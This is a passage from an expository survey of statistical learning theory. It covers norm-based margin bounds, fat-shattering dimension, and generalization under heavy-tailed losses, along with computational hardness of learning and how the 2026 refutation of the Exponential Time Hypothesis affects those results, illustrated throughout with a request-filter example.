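Neural networks can often fit random labels, and bounds that count labellings are then useless. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) point this out in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* and prove a margin bound based on the size of the weights instead. Ignoring logarithms, it has the same form as the linear bound, with B replaced by the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction factor. A layer's spectral norm is the most that its weight matrix can stretch a vector. For ReLU networks, the product of these norms limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

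Dividing by this product is necessary because rescaling the weights can enlarge unnormalized margins without improving the classifier, a problem that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) discusses. For example, multiplying the last layer of a ReLU network by 1,000 makes every margin 1,000 times as large but changes no prediction.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 images, once with correct labels and once with random ones. The gap between test and training error closely followed the product of spectral norms. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The raw margins looked similar for correct and random labels, while the normalized margins were clearly smaller for random labels. This is evidence that the bound measures something relevant to generalization, but not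 that it gives usable sample sizes, since the experiments compared margin distributions instead of computing a guarantee.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An earlier proof removed one layer at a time and lost a factor of 2 at each, or 2^D for D layers. Golowich and colleagues arranged the proof so that these factors build up inside a logarithm, which reduces the loss to about √D. For inputs of length at most R and layers with Frobenius norms M₁, …, M_D, the complexity is at most

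R(√(2D ln 2) + 1) · M₁M₂…M_D/√m.

The product of the norms can still make the bound very large. With ten layers of norm 2, inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, reducing the complexity penalty to 0.05 takes about 37 billion examples. Even a norm of 2 is small, since a layer that only copies 316 inputs has a Frobenius norm of 17.8. Golowich and colleagues also proved a bound with no explicit dependence on depth or width, but it falls only as m^(−1/4) and still contains the product. Their lower bound shows that some dependence on the product is generally unavoidable for classes defined by such norms, and that limiting spectral norms alone can't give a bound independent of width.

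### Fat-shattering dimension

The pseudo-dimension ignores how far the functions lie above or below the reference levels. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, written fat_γ, requires a minimum difference. It is the largest number of points x₁, …, xₙ for which there are levels r₁, …, rₙ such that, for every way of marking the points high or low, some function in the class satisfies

f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ/2 at the high points and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ/2 at the low points.

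For the linear scores above, fat_γ is at most (2BR/γ)², whatever the number of features.

A finite fat_γ can't guarantee an error below γ. Consider all functions on an interval with values strictly between 0 and γ. None of them varies by as much as γ, so fat_γ is 0. But for any sample, some function is close to 0 on the sample and close to γ everywhere else, so its sample average differs from its expected value by almost γ. A finite fat_γ can at best guarantee an error of γ + ε, where more data reduces ε.

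Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) showed in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* that a bounded class achieves this uniformly if and only if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale above γ. The same condition determines whether a learner can predict real-valued labels with an average absolute error at most γ/2 + ε above the best in the class. Their sample size has the right dependence on ε up to logarithmic factors. *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (2023) had avoided these factors, but only for an error of Cγ + ε with a constant C larger than 1.

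In October 2026, *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* combined the two. For functions with values between −1 and 1 and d = fat_γ, a sample of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²

is enough for every sample average to be within γ + ε of its expectation, with probability at least 1 − δ. For every γ and d, some class needs this many examples once ε and δ are small enough.

Ordinary chaining loses a constant factor in the scale. Here the covers exist only at radii above γ/2. As the radii approach γ/2, successive representatives can remain almost γ apart, so the corrections don't shrink to zero. The new proof moves each representative towards the previous one while keeping the functions it has to cover within the same radius. If the radii are R and r, with R larger than r, the two representatives can then be kept at most √(R² − r²) apart, instead of R + r. For radii of 0.11 and 0.10, this reduces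 the maximum distance from 0.21 to about 0.046.

The theorem is most useful when the dimension at one scale is all that is known about a class. For linear scores with BR = 1, γ = ε = 0.1 and d = 400, it gives a sample size of order 40,000 for an error of 0.2. The direct bound 2BR/√m gives only 100 for the same error, before adding the confidence term, because it uses the linear structure at every scale.

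## Handling losses that have no upper limit

The bounds so far assume that the loss on a single prediction has an upper limit. This holds for a loss of 0 or 1, but many common losses are unbounded. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists the squared loss and the cross-entropy loss among the standard examples. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct label, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) gives importance weighting as another example. A developer who trains on data from one source but wants a guarantee for another multiplies each loss by how much more likely the example is under the second source than under the first, and this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

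### How the average fails

For a loss between 0 and B, one example can move the average by up to B/m, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of

m ≥ B² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

for one fixed rule.

The dependence on B comes from the problem and not just the proof, because most samples can miss a rare large loss, as with the earlier sample of 370 requests. To compare the remedies, suppose that one request in 100,000 leads to a loss of a million and the rest lead to none, so the filter's expected loss is 10 per request. A sample of 10,000 requests has a 90.5% chance of containing no large loss, in which case its average loss is zero. Each large loss in the sample adds 100 to the average, so no sample of this size has an average near 10.

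Using ERM to choose between filters is dangerous. If a second filter has a loss of exactly 1 on every request, its expected loss is a tenth of the first filter's, but ERM still picks the first in 90.5% of samples.

Suppose the developer wants to estimate the first filter's expected loss to within 5 at δ = 0.001. With B equal to a million, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 152 billion requests.

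### Clipping the loss

Clipping, which means counting every loss above some limit B as B, requires the fewest assumptions. All the earlier results then apply, with a sample size that grows with B², but the guarantee covers only the clipped loss. In the example, clipping at 1,000 lowers the expected loss from 10 to 0.01, so the guarantee leaves out nearly all of the expected harm.

The developer can bound how much clipping lowers the expected loss by assuming an upper bound on the second moment, E[ℓ²], where ℓ is the loss on one request. Since (ℓ − 2B)² is never negative, ℓ − B is at most ℓ²/(4B), so clipping at B lowers the expected loss by at most E[ℓ²]/(4B). The second moment in the example is 10^7, so clipping at 500,000 lowers the expected loss by at most 5, and the actual reduction is exactly 5.

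### Assuming light tails

A loss with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with scale s if

E[exp(λ(ℓ − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every λ.

Large deviations are then about as rare as for a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so 2s² ln(2/δ)/ε² examples are enough. A loss with range B satisfies the condition with s = B/2, which gives Hoeffding's formula.

A sub-exponential loss has to satisfy the inequality only for λ between −1/b and 1/b, for some b. The error is then at most the larger of s√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) and 2b ln(2/δ)/m. For large m the first term is larger, and the bound is the same as if the inequality held for every λ. The weaker assumption covers the squared error when the labels contain normally distributed noise. Mendelson (2014) points out in *Learning without Concentration* that the theory for bounded losses excludes this basic case.

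Light tails are a strong assumption. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, note that requiring a variable to be sub-Gaussian with a scale close to its standard deviation σ also restricts every higher moment. The loss in the example has a σ of about 3,162, but the smallest scale s that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 208,000. The test case still requires about 26 billion requests.

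Knowing the variance as well as the range reduces the required sample far more. Bernstein's inequality, which uses both, lowers it to about 7.1 million requests in the test case. If the range is unknown or infinite, the developer has to rely on moments alone.

### Assuming a bounded moment

Cortes and colleagues assume that E[ℓ^α] is finite for some α. For α above 2, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class satisfies

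risk ≤ training risk + 2Λ · (E[ℓ^α])^(1/α) · √((d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ))/m),

where d is the pseudo-dimension of the losses and Λ depends only on α. For α = 4, Λ is about 1.19. With d = 21, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 3.9% of the fourth root of E[ℓ⁴].

The proof reduces the problem to yes-or-no events:

1. The expected loss equals the area under the curve Pr[ℓ > t], for t from 0 upwards.
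2. For each rule and each t, "the loss exceeds t" is an event that either happens or doesn't, so VC theory applies to all these events at once. A relative version of the VC bound shows that an event of probability P has a frequency in the sample of at least P − ε√P, so the error shrinks for rare events.
3. Adding up the errors gives ε times the area under √Pr[ℓ > t]. This area is finite because Pr[ℓ > t] falls at least as fast as 1/t^α, with α above 2.

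If the error were ε at every level instead of ε√P, the total would be infinite. Vapnik had stated one-sided bounds of this kind earlier, but Cortes and colleagues found his proofs incorrect or incomplete. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) later improved their bounds by using covering numbers.

A second moment is enough to keep the risk from being much higher than the training risk. Because no loss is below zero, a few extreme values can't pull the average far down. For one fixed rule, with probability at least 1 − δ,

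risk ≤ average loss + √(2E[ℓ²] ln(1/δ)/m).

A developer who sees no losses in 10,000 requests, and knows by some means that E[ℓ²] is at most 10^7, can therefore conclude at δ = 0.001 that the expected loss is at most 118. In October 2026, *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* proved a bound that holds for all rules in a class at once. It has the same form as the Rademacher bound for bounded losses, with the second moment in place of the range.

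If the loss is only guaranteed to have a finite moment of some order q between 1 and 2, its variance can be infinite and learning slows down. Lugosi and Mendelson give the best possible error for estimating a mean from m examples as order m^(−(1 − 1/q)). For q = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times when the variance is finite. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (2026) notes that if only the mean is finite, no fixed power of m works for every distribution.

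### Replacing the average

The one-sided bound certifies a rule the developer has already chosen. An agnostic guarantee also requires that the best rule's estimated risk not be far above its true risk, and a single huge loss can raise the sample average that far. If only the variance σ² is known, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the average's error by σ/√(δm) with probability at least 1 − δ, and this bound is nearly tight for some distributions with finite variance.

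Median-of-means does better when δ is small:

1. Split the sample into k blocks of equal size, where k is 8 ln(1/δ) rounded up.
2. Compute the average loss in each block.
3. Return the median of these averages.

By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average is within 2σ√(k/m) of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half the blocks are. This is like getting at least k/2 heads from k coins that each land heads with probability at most 1/4, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of that by e^(−k/8), which is at most δ. Ignoring the rounding of k, the error is at most

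σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/m).

Catoni's estimator has smaller constants. The ordinary average is the number y for which the deviations ℓ − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator is the y for which they add up to zero after each passes through a function that grows only logarithmically, so a huge loss has little influence. The table gives the guaranteed errors as multiples of σ/√m, for large m.

| δ | Average (Chebyshev) | Median-of-means | Catoni's estimator |
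|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 12.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| 10^−6 | 1,000 | 21.1 | 5.4 |

At δ = 0.01, median-of-means has a worse guarantee than the plain average. At δ = 0.001, its error bound is about half the average's, and the test case needs about 90 million requests instead of 400 million. Catoni's estimator needs only about 6.1 million, but the developer has to know an upper bound on the variance to compute it, which median-of-means does not require. Both estimators also depend on δ. Lugosi and Mendelson show that, when finite variance is the only assumption, no single estimator can have errors of this order at widely different values of δ.

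Robust estimators can hide the rare, large losses that a safety analysis is meant to find. With 10,000 requests and δ = 0.001, there are 56 blocks of about 180 requests. If the sample contains one disaster, that block's average is about 5,600 and the other 55 averages are zero, so the median is zero. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which allows an error of 473 at this sample size, but the developer should still examine the largest losses separately. One could also try to bound the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over, say, the worst 1% of cases. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) describes learning guarantees for this measure under heavy tails as largely open.

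### From estimators to learners

Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2014), in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses*, replace the training error in ERM with Catoni's estimate and choose the rule with the lowest estimate. For a finite class, this requires almost no extra data. If every rule in the checklist class of 2^20 rules has a loss variance of at most 1/4, the maximum for a loss between 0 and 1, the guarantee needs about 15,370 requests at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. That is only about 40 more than the agnostic bound for bounded losses, although the loss can now be arbitrarily large. Brownlees and colleagues extend the method to infinite classes by chaining, again assuming a known bound on the variance. In their simulations of regression and clustering, it clearly outperformed ordinary ERM on heavy-tailed data.

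Median-of-means also works for whole classes. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, assume a finite moment of order p, with p above 1 and at most 2, and let v bound the p-th central moment of every function in the class. If N functions are enough to approximate the class, the sample size is of order

(v/ε^p)^(1/(p−1)) · (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

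For p = 2, this is v/ε² times the logarithms, as for bounded losses. The proof uses two ghost samples and swaps block averages instead of single examples, which allows the approximation to fail on a few blocks that contain extreme values. The constants are too large for the theorem to give a practical sample size. With p = 2, v = 1 and ε = 0.05, it requires at least 287 billion examples.

For regression with the squared loss, Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, compare candidate functions in pairs. They divide the data into three parts:

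1. The first part serves to estimate how far apart two functions are. If they are too close for a reliable comparison, the match is a draw.
2. The second part is split into blocks, and a function wins a match if it has the lower average squared error on most of them. Functions that lose no match advance.
3. On the third part, a different kind of match picks out a function whose risk is close to the best.

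Linear regression on n features illustrates the tournament's advantage over ERM when the noise has standard deviation σ and is known only to have finite variance. ERM is guaranteed an error of order σ√(n/m)/δ in the weights, which at δ = 0.001 is a thousand times larger than σ√(n/m), up to a constant. The tournament achieves an error of order σ√(n/m) with a failure probability that falls exponentially in n.

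### The small-ball method

Mendelson's 2014 paper shows that ordinary ERM can still succeed when averages are unreliable, because part of the proof needs only a lower bound. Let f* be the best function in a convex class and f any other. The difference between their squared errors on an example (x, y) is

(f(x) − f*(x))² + 2(f(x) − f*(x))(f*(x) − y).

ERM never returns a function for which the average of this difference is positive, since f* would fit the sample better. To prove that ERM returns a function close to f*, it is therefore enough to show that the average is positive for every f far from f*. The first term is a square, so extreme values can only increase it.

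For example, suppose a variable Z is 200 with probability 10^−8 and 1 otherwise. Its mean square is 1.0004. If we draw samples of size 10,000, about one sample in 10,000 contains the value 200, and the average square in that sample is about 5. No sample has an average square below 1.

To bound the first term from below, Mendelson assumes a small-ball condition. There must be constants u and Q above zero such that, for any two functions in the class, their difference g satisfies

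Pr[ |g(x)| ≥ u√(E[g²]) ] ≥ Q.

In a large sample, at least Qm/2 examples then almost certainly have |g(x)| of this size, so the average of g² is at least Qu²/2 times its expected value. The condition allows g to have very heavy tails. The second term, which involves the noise, needs a separate bound. With heavy-tailed noise that bound can be weak at small δ, and the tournament improves on ERM in this case.

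The condition does not help with rare disasters. If two functions differ only on one request in 100,000, Q is at most 10^−5. One term in the failure probability in Mendelson's theorem is exp(−mQ²/2), and getting it below 0.001 would take about 138 billion examples. *Extending the small-ball method* (Mendelson, 2017) removes the requirement that the same constants work for every function, but still needs other conditions on the class.

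### Checking a moment assumption

In the example, the variance was known because the loss distribution was made up. A developer who estimated the variance from a sample of 10,000 requests would get zero 90.5% of the time, and would then calculate an error margin of zero.

A larger sample doesn't make it possible to verify a moment bound from data alone. If a loss of a billion with probability 10^−6 is added to any system, about 99% of samples of size 10,000 are unchanged, but the expected loss rises by about 1,000 and the second moment by about 10^12. Any statistical test that accepts a moment bound for the original system will accept it almost as often for the altered one. For larger samples, the same construction works with a rarer and larger loss. Lugosi and Mendelson use a related argument to prove that no estimator of the mean can achieve an error of smaller order than σ√(ln(1/δ)/m).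 They pair two distributions with different means so that samples from the two are identical with probability at least 2δ, which forces any estimator to fail on one of them with probability at least δ.

A sample can cast doubt on a moment bound, for instance if a few losses account for most of the average square, but it can't confirm one, so the bound has to come from knowledge of the system. If the filter screens payments and the bank's software rejects any transfer above $10,000, the loss per request has a limit, provided the software enforces this rule for every type of request and one request can't trigger several transfers. Without such a limit, the developer can still give a guarantee for the clipped loss, and should state the clipping limit with it.

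## Checking that the learner can be run in reasonable time

The bounds so far cover the number of examples but not the computing time. In the checklist class, each rule adds up some of the features and compares the total with a fixed threshold. Going from 20 features to 100 raises the sample size in the realizable setting only from 370 requests to 1,479. But an exhaustive search for a checklist that fits those requests may have to test up to 2^100 candidates, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that tested a billion billion per second.

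*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that, by the fundamental theorem, VC dimension determines how much data a learner needs, but the theorem's upper bound relies on ERM, which in its naive form tries every hypothesis. Blumer and colleagues ended their 1989 paper by suggesting that there might be trade-offs between sample size and the effort of finding a rule that fits.

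### Efficient PAC learning

A learner is efficient if it meets the PAC definition and its running time grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of features n and the length of the correct rule's description. Since reading an example takes time, an efficient learner uses only polynomially many examples. The rule it returns must also be quick to apply. Otherwise, a learner could postpone the work by returning the raw sample with an instruction to search for the best rule when a new example needs a label.

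A linear filter can be found in reasonable time if there is one that classifies every request correctly. Each training request gives one linear inequality in the weights and the threshold, and linear programming solves these inequalities in polynomial time.

### Three lists of conditions

Suppose the features are answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the request contains a link, and the developer wants a rule that an auditor can read. The rule has three lists of conditions, each requiring certain features to be "yes" and others "no". It flags a request that meets every condition on at least one list. This rule is an OR of three ANDs, called a 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form).

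In 1988, Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved that finding a 3-term DNF that fits a sample is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof starts from graph colouring. Given a graph, the task is to colour each vertex red, green or blue so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, which is known to be NP-hard. Give each vertex its own feature and build a sample as follows:

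1. For each vertex i, add an unsafe request in which feature i is "no" and all the others are "yes".
2. For each edge between vertices i and j, add a safe request in which features i and j are "no" and all the others are "yes".

If the graph has a valid colouring, a 3-term DNF fits this sample. The red list requires a "yes" for every vertex that is not red, and the other two lists work the same way. The request for a vertex meets the list for that vertex's colour. The request for an edge meets no list, because for each list at least one of the edge's vertices has a different colour.

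Conversely, suppose three lists fit the sample. We colour each vertex according to a list that its request meets. If neighbours i and j had the same colour, both their requests would meet the same list. That list can't require a "yes" on feature i or j, and it can't require a "no" on any feature, since no feature is "no" in both requests. The safe request for the edge would then also meet the list, which contradicts the assumption that the lists fit the sample.

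This also rules out efficient proper learning. If D is uniform over the sample and ε is less than the probability of a single request, a proper learner must, with high probability, return a rule that fits every request, and so solve the colouring problem. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, can do this.

An improper learner avoids the problem. Multiplying out the lists turns a 3-term DNF into an AND of ORs. For example, "(a and b) or c or e" is the same rule as "(a or c or e) and (b or c or e)". Every 3-term DNF is therefore a 3-CNF, an AND of clauses that each contain at most three conditions joined by OR. Learning a 3-CNF is easy:

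1. List all the possible clauses. With 20 features there are 9,120 clauses on three different features, and shorter clauses can be built from these.
2. Delete every clause that is false for some unsafe request in the sample.
3. Flag a request if all the remaining clauses are true for it.

The clauses of the correct rule are true for every unsafe request, so the learner keeps them all. Each safe request makes at least one of them false, so the learned rule doesn't flag it. The learned rule therefore fits the whole sample.

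Learning with 3-CNFs instead of 3-term DNFs requires a larger sample. There are at most 3^60 3-term DNFs on 20 features, so the finite-class bound gives 1,411 requests for a learner that could search them all. There are up to 2^9120 3-CNFs, for which the bound is 126,523 requests, about 90 times as many. The 3-CNFs are also the richer class by VC dimension. Their dimension is at least 1,140, because they shatter the 1,140 requests with exactly three features set to "no", while the dimension of the 3-term DNFs is at most 95. But checking 9,120 clauses on 126,523 requests takes about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds, whereas a search through the DNFs could have to check about 4 × 10^28 of them.

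A hardness result for proper learning therefore concerns the form of the output. It means that no efficient method always produces three readable lists, but an efficient method may still predict just as well with a rule of another form. The 100-feature checklist is similar. Finding weights of 0 or 1 that fit a sample is NP-hard, but if a perfect checklist exists, an SVM quickly finds a linear filter that fits. The guarantee for the linear filter requires 5,987 requests, compared with 1,479 for the checklist.

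### What NP-hardness can rule out

Linear programming no longer works if no linear filter fits the sample. Finding the linear filter with the lowest training error is NP-hard when the number of features can grow. In 2006, two groups independently proved that even if some linear filter is right on 99% of a sample, finding one that is right on 51% is NP-hard.

For a fixed number of features, the search takes time polynomial in the sample size, but this helps little because linear filters on 20 features can label the 232,000 requests of the agnostic guarantee in about 10^89 ways. The developer may therefore be unable to run ERM, which the guarantee assumed. In practice, one would minimize a smoother loss and use the resulting filter. Uniform convergence still covers that filter, so with 99% confidence, its true error is at most five percentage points above its training error, which the developer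 can compute. However, the developer loses the assurance that no other linear filter is much better.

These results don't apply to improper learners, and NP-hardness results rarely do. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that if the usual kinds of reduction showed learning general circuits to be NP-hard, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Most researchers believe that this hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes above NP, is infinite. Researchers have therefore used stronger assumptions to rule out every efficient learner.

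### Hardness from cryptography and random formulas

Michael Kearns and Valiant used RSA and related public-key encryption systems to show that Boolean formulas and shallow networks of threshold units are hard to learn. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits and so produce any number of labelled examples, each an encrypted message paired with the bit inside it. The correct rule is decryption, which a small circuit can compute with the secret key built in. A learner that predicted the bits in fresh messages would break the encryption, whatever form its rule took. The VC dimensions of these classes grow only polynomially, so the difficulty is computation rather than the amount of data needed.

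Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov applied the argument to a cryptosystem based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Breaking the cryptosystem is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in such a grid. Decryption is simple enough for an AND of linear filters to perform. If the lattice problem is hard, no efficient learner exists for ANDs of n^c linear filters, for any fixed c above zero, even if a perfect rule exists.

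For DNFs with any number of terms, Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz assumed instead that no efficient algorithm can certify that random satisfiability formulas have no solution. They turned formulas into labelled samples so that a formula with a solution gives a sample that some DNF fits, while a random formula gives nearly random labels. A learner would do well on the first kind of sample and badly on the second, so its test error would distinguish the two. *On Learning vs. Refutation* points out that even the strongest plausible version of the assumption rules out only running times up to about n^(log n), while the best DNF learner it reports, by Klivans and Servedio, takes time exponential in roughly n^(1/3).

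### Learning from averages only

Some lower bounds need no unproven assumption but apply only to restricted learners. In the statistical query (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced, the learner never sees individual examples. Under the definition in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026), the learner chooses a function Φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and receives some number within τ of the expected value of Φ. An efficient SQ learner asks polynomially many queries, with tolerances no smaller than 1 over a polynomial. A developer can answer a query by averaging Φ over a sample, which takes about 10.6 million examples for τ = 0.001 and 99% confidence. Gradient descent fits the model if it uses the data only to estimate average gradients.

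Parity is the standard hard example. Each rule in the class picks a subset of n yes-or-no features and flags a request if an odd number of them are "yes". There are 2^n such rules, so 100 features again require 1,479 examples. Gaussian elimination finds the subset quickly, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2.

An SQ learner cannot do this. If requests are uniformly random, any two parities agree on exactly half of them, so the parities are uncorrelated. A query can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities, just as a vector of length 1 can have a component above τ in at most 1/τ² perpendicular directions. If the target is any other parity, the oracle may answer as if the labels were coin tosses. With τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of the 1.3 × 10^30 parities, so the learner needs on the order of 10^24 queries.

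The lower bound is therefore unconditional, but it applies only within the model, and an efficient algorithm for parity exists outside it. That algorithm, Gaussian elimination, fails if annotators flip 10% of the labels at random, because some of the equations are then wrong. The resulting problem, learning parity with noise, has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

Statistical query (SQ) learners tolerate random label noise. Flipping a random 10% of labels multiplies every correlation with the label by 0.8, and the learner can correct for this by dividing by 0.8. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) describes how Kearns's result led to polynomial-time learners for linear rules with random label noise, without any assumption about the distribution of the inputs. A developer whose only problem is random annotation errors therefore has a much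 easier task than one facing the full agnostic setting.

A common way to make learning efficient is to add r computed features that turn every rule in a class into a linear one. If the features are quick to compute, linear programming then learns the class in time polynomial in r and n. Patel constructed a class of DNFs that an SQ learner can learn efficiently to an error of 0.01, although making the class linear requires r to grow faster than any polynomial. A class can therefore be easy to learn even if no polynomial number of extra features makes it linear.

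### What changed in 2026

Another group of lower bounds rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of three-part OR clauses. According to the ETH, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn). In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's running time as a polynomial times

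2^O(n log log n/√(log n)),

in which the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

In July, Cavalar and colleagues had assumed the randomized version of the ETH, which the new algorithms also refute. Under that assumption, learning monotone formulas (those with AND and OR but no negation) of size n on n features takes time at least n^(c log n), for some constant c. This holds even if the learner may return a considerably larger monotone circuit, a setting they call semi-proper. Bshouty (2023), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes*, describes a result by Koch, Strassle and Tan that used the same assumption for learners that must return a DNF.

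The proofs that derive these bounds from the ETH are still valid, but because the ETH has been refuted, they no longer establish the bounds, which may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, and shows that it is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm running in time 2^(n^(1−a)) for any constant a above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent still exceeds n^(1−a) for large n. Many bounds based on the ETH survive under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent.

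The monotone-formula result appears to be one of them. Its proof turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a learning problem with N = 2^O(√n) features, so a learner with running time N^((log N)^(1−a)) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(n^(1−a/2)), contradicting the randomized form of the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Learning would still take more than polynomial time. Someone would have to recheck finer bounds one at a time, because Brunner and colleagues' method can't distinguish logarithmic factors in the exponent.

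Brunner and colleagues also cite a paper by Xiaoyu Li, posted on October 29, on what the refutation means for learning theory. Li proposes a family of replacement assumptions. For each constant c above zero, the assumption is that no randomized algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms refute the assumption for c below 1/2 and leave it open for larger c.

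The other hardness results are still supported. The NP-hardness result for learning 3-term DNFs assumes only that NP problems have no efficient algorithms. The results based on random formulas assume that no polynomial-time method exists, and the new running time is far from polynomial. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that unconditional lower bounds have become more important, which favours the SQ results despite their narrower scope.

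Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarizes the Unique Games Conjecture as the claim that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, so learning results that assumed the conjecture are now NP-hardness results. For example, Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues used it in 2011 to show that finding a threshold rule of a fixed polynomial degree that fits 51% of a sample is hard, even if some rule of the same degree fits 99%.

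The status of the cryptographic assumptions is less clear. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so we can't say that any particular learning result has been undermined. Kearns and Valiant's conclusion would lose its support only if an attack ran in polynomial time on the problems they used.

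### Linear filters when no filter is perfect

For the running example, the most relevant question is how well an efficient algorithm can do when no linear filter is perfect. The answer is discouraging for arbitrary input distributions, even if the learner is improper. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Kou and Meka, 2025) notes that for yes-or-no features, it is hard to do even slightly better than guessing. Researchers therefore add assumptions about the inputs while leaving the labels arbitrary.

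A common assumption is that the features are Gaussian, meaning independent and normally distributed. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that the problem stays hard under this assumption even if the threshold is fixed at zero. The proof relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of telling noisy linear equations in a secret vector, modulo some number, from equations with random right-hand sides. It converts each right-hand side into a label, safe or unsafe. No linear filter beats guessing if the right-hand sides are random, but if there is a secret vector, the filter that uses it as its weights does noticeably better. A good enough learner would therefore solve LWE.

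Huang and Juba show that if LWE is as hard as researchers believe, no polynomial-time learner gets within 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) of the best filter's error, for any c above zero. The refutation of the ETH doesn't affect this result, because they assume only that LWE has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−a)) for a constant a above zero, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are slower than that.

The best known algorithms nearly match this limit. One method approximates linear filters by polynomials in the features and fits the polynomial by linear programming, in time n^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial in n for any fixed ε. The polynomial is an improper rule, but *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives a learner that returns a linear filter in the same time. For 20 features and ε = 0.05, n^(1/ε²) is about 10^520. The hardness result applies only as n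 grows, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm for a fixed 20 features.

Running times become polynomial if the developer accepts a weaker target. Zheng (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*, gives a proper learner whose error is at most C times the best filter's error plus ε, for a constant C, in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. It covers log-concave distributions, which include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex regions. If C were 10, the guarantee would be useful when the best filter errs on 0.1% of requests but worthless when it errs on 10%. For uniformly random yes-or-no features, *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* achieves an error of η^O(1) + ε when an adversary corrupts a fraction η of the examples. If the exponent were 1/4, corrupting 1% of examples would allow an error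 of about 32%.

A learner can also do better if it may choose inputs and ask for their labels, which are called membership queries. *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) gives such a learner for linear filters on Gaussian features, with a running time polynomial in n times 2^poly(1/ε). Under standard assumptions, no learner restricted to random examples can match this. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a proper learner with running time poly(n/ε) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶), and a result of November 2026 gives one for uniform yes-or-no features with running time poly(n) + 2^poly(1/ε). All three running times are polynomial in n but grow very quickly as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.05, (1/ε)^(1/ε⁶) has about 83 million digits. Queries are also hard to use for a request filter, because an annotator can't label a list of 20 numbers unless someone writes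 a request that has those features.

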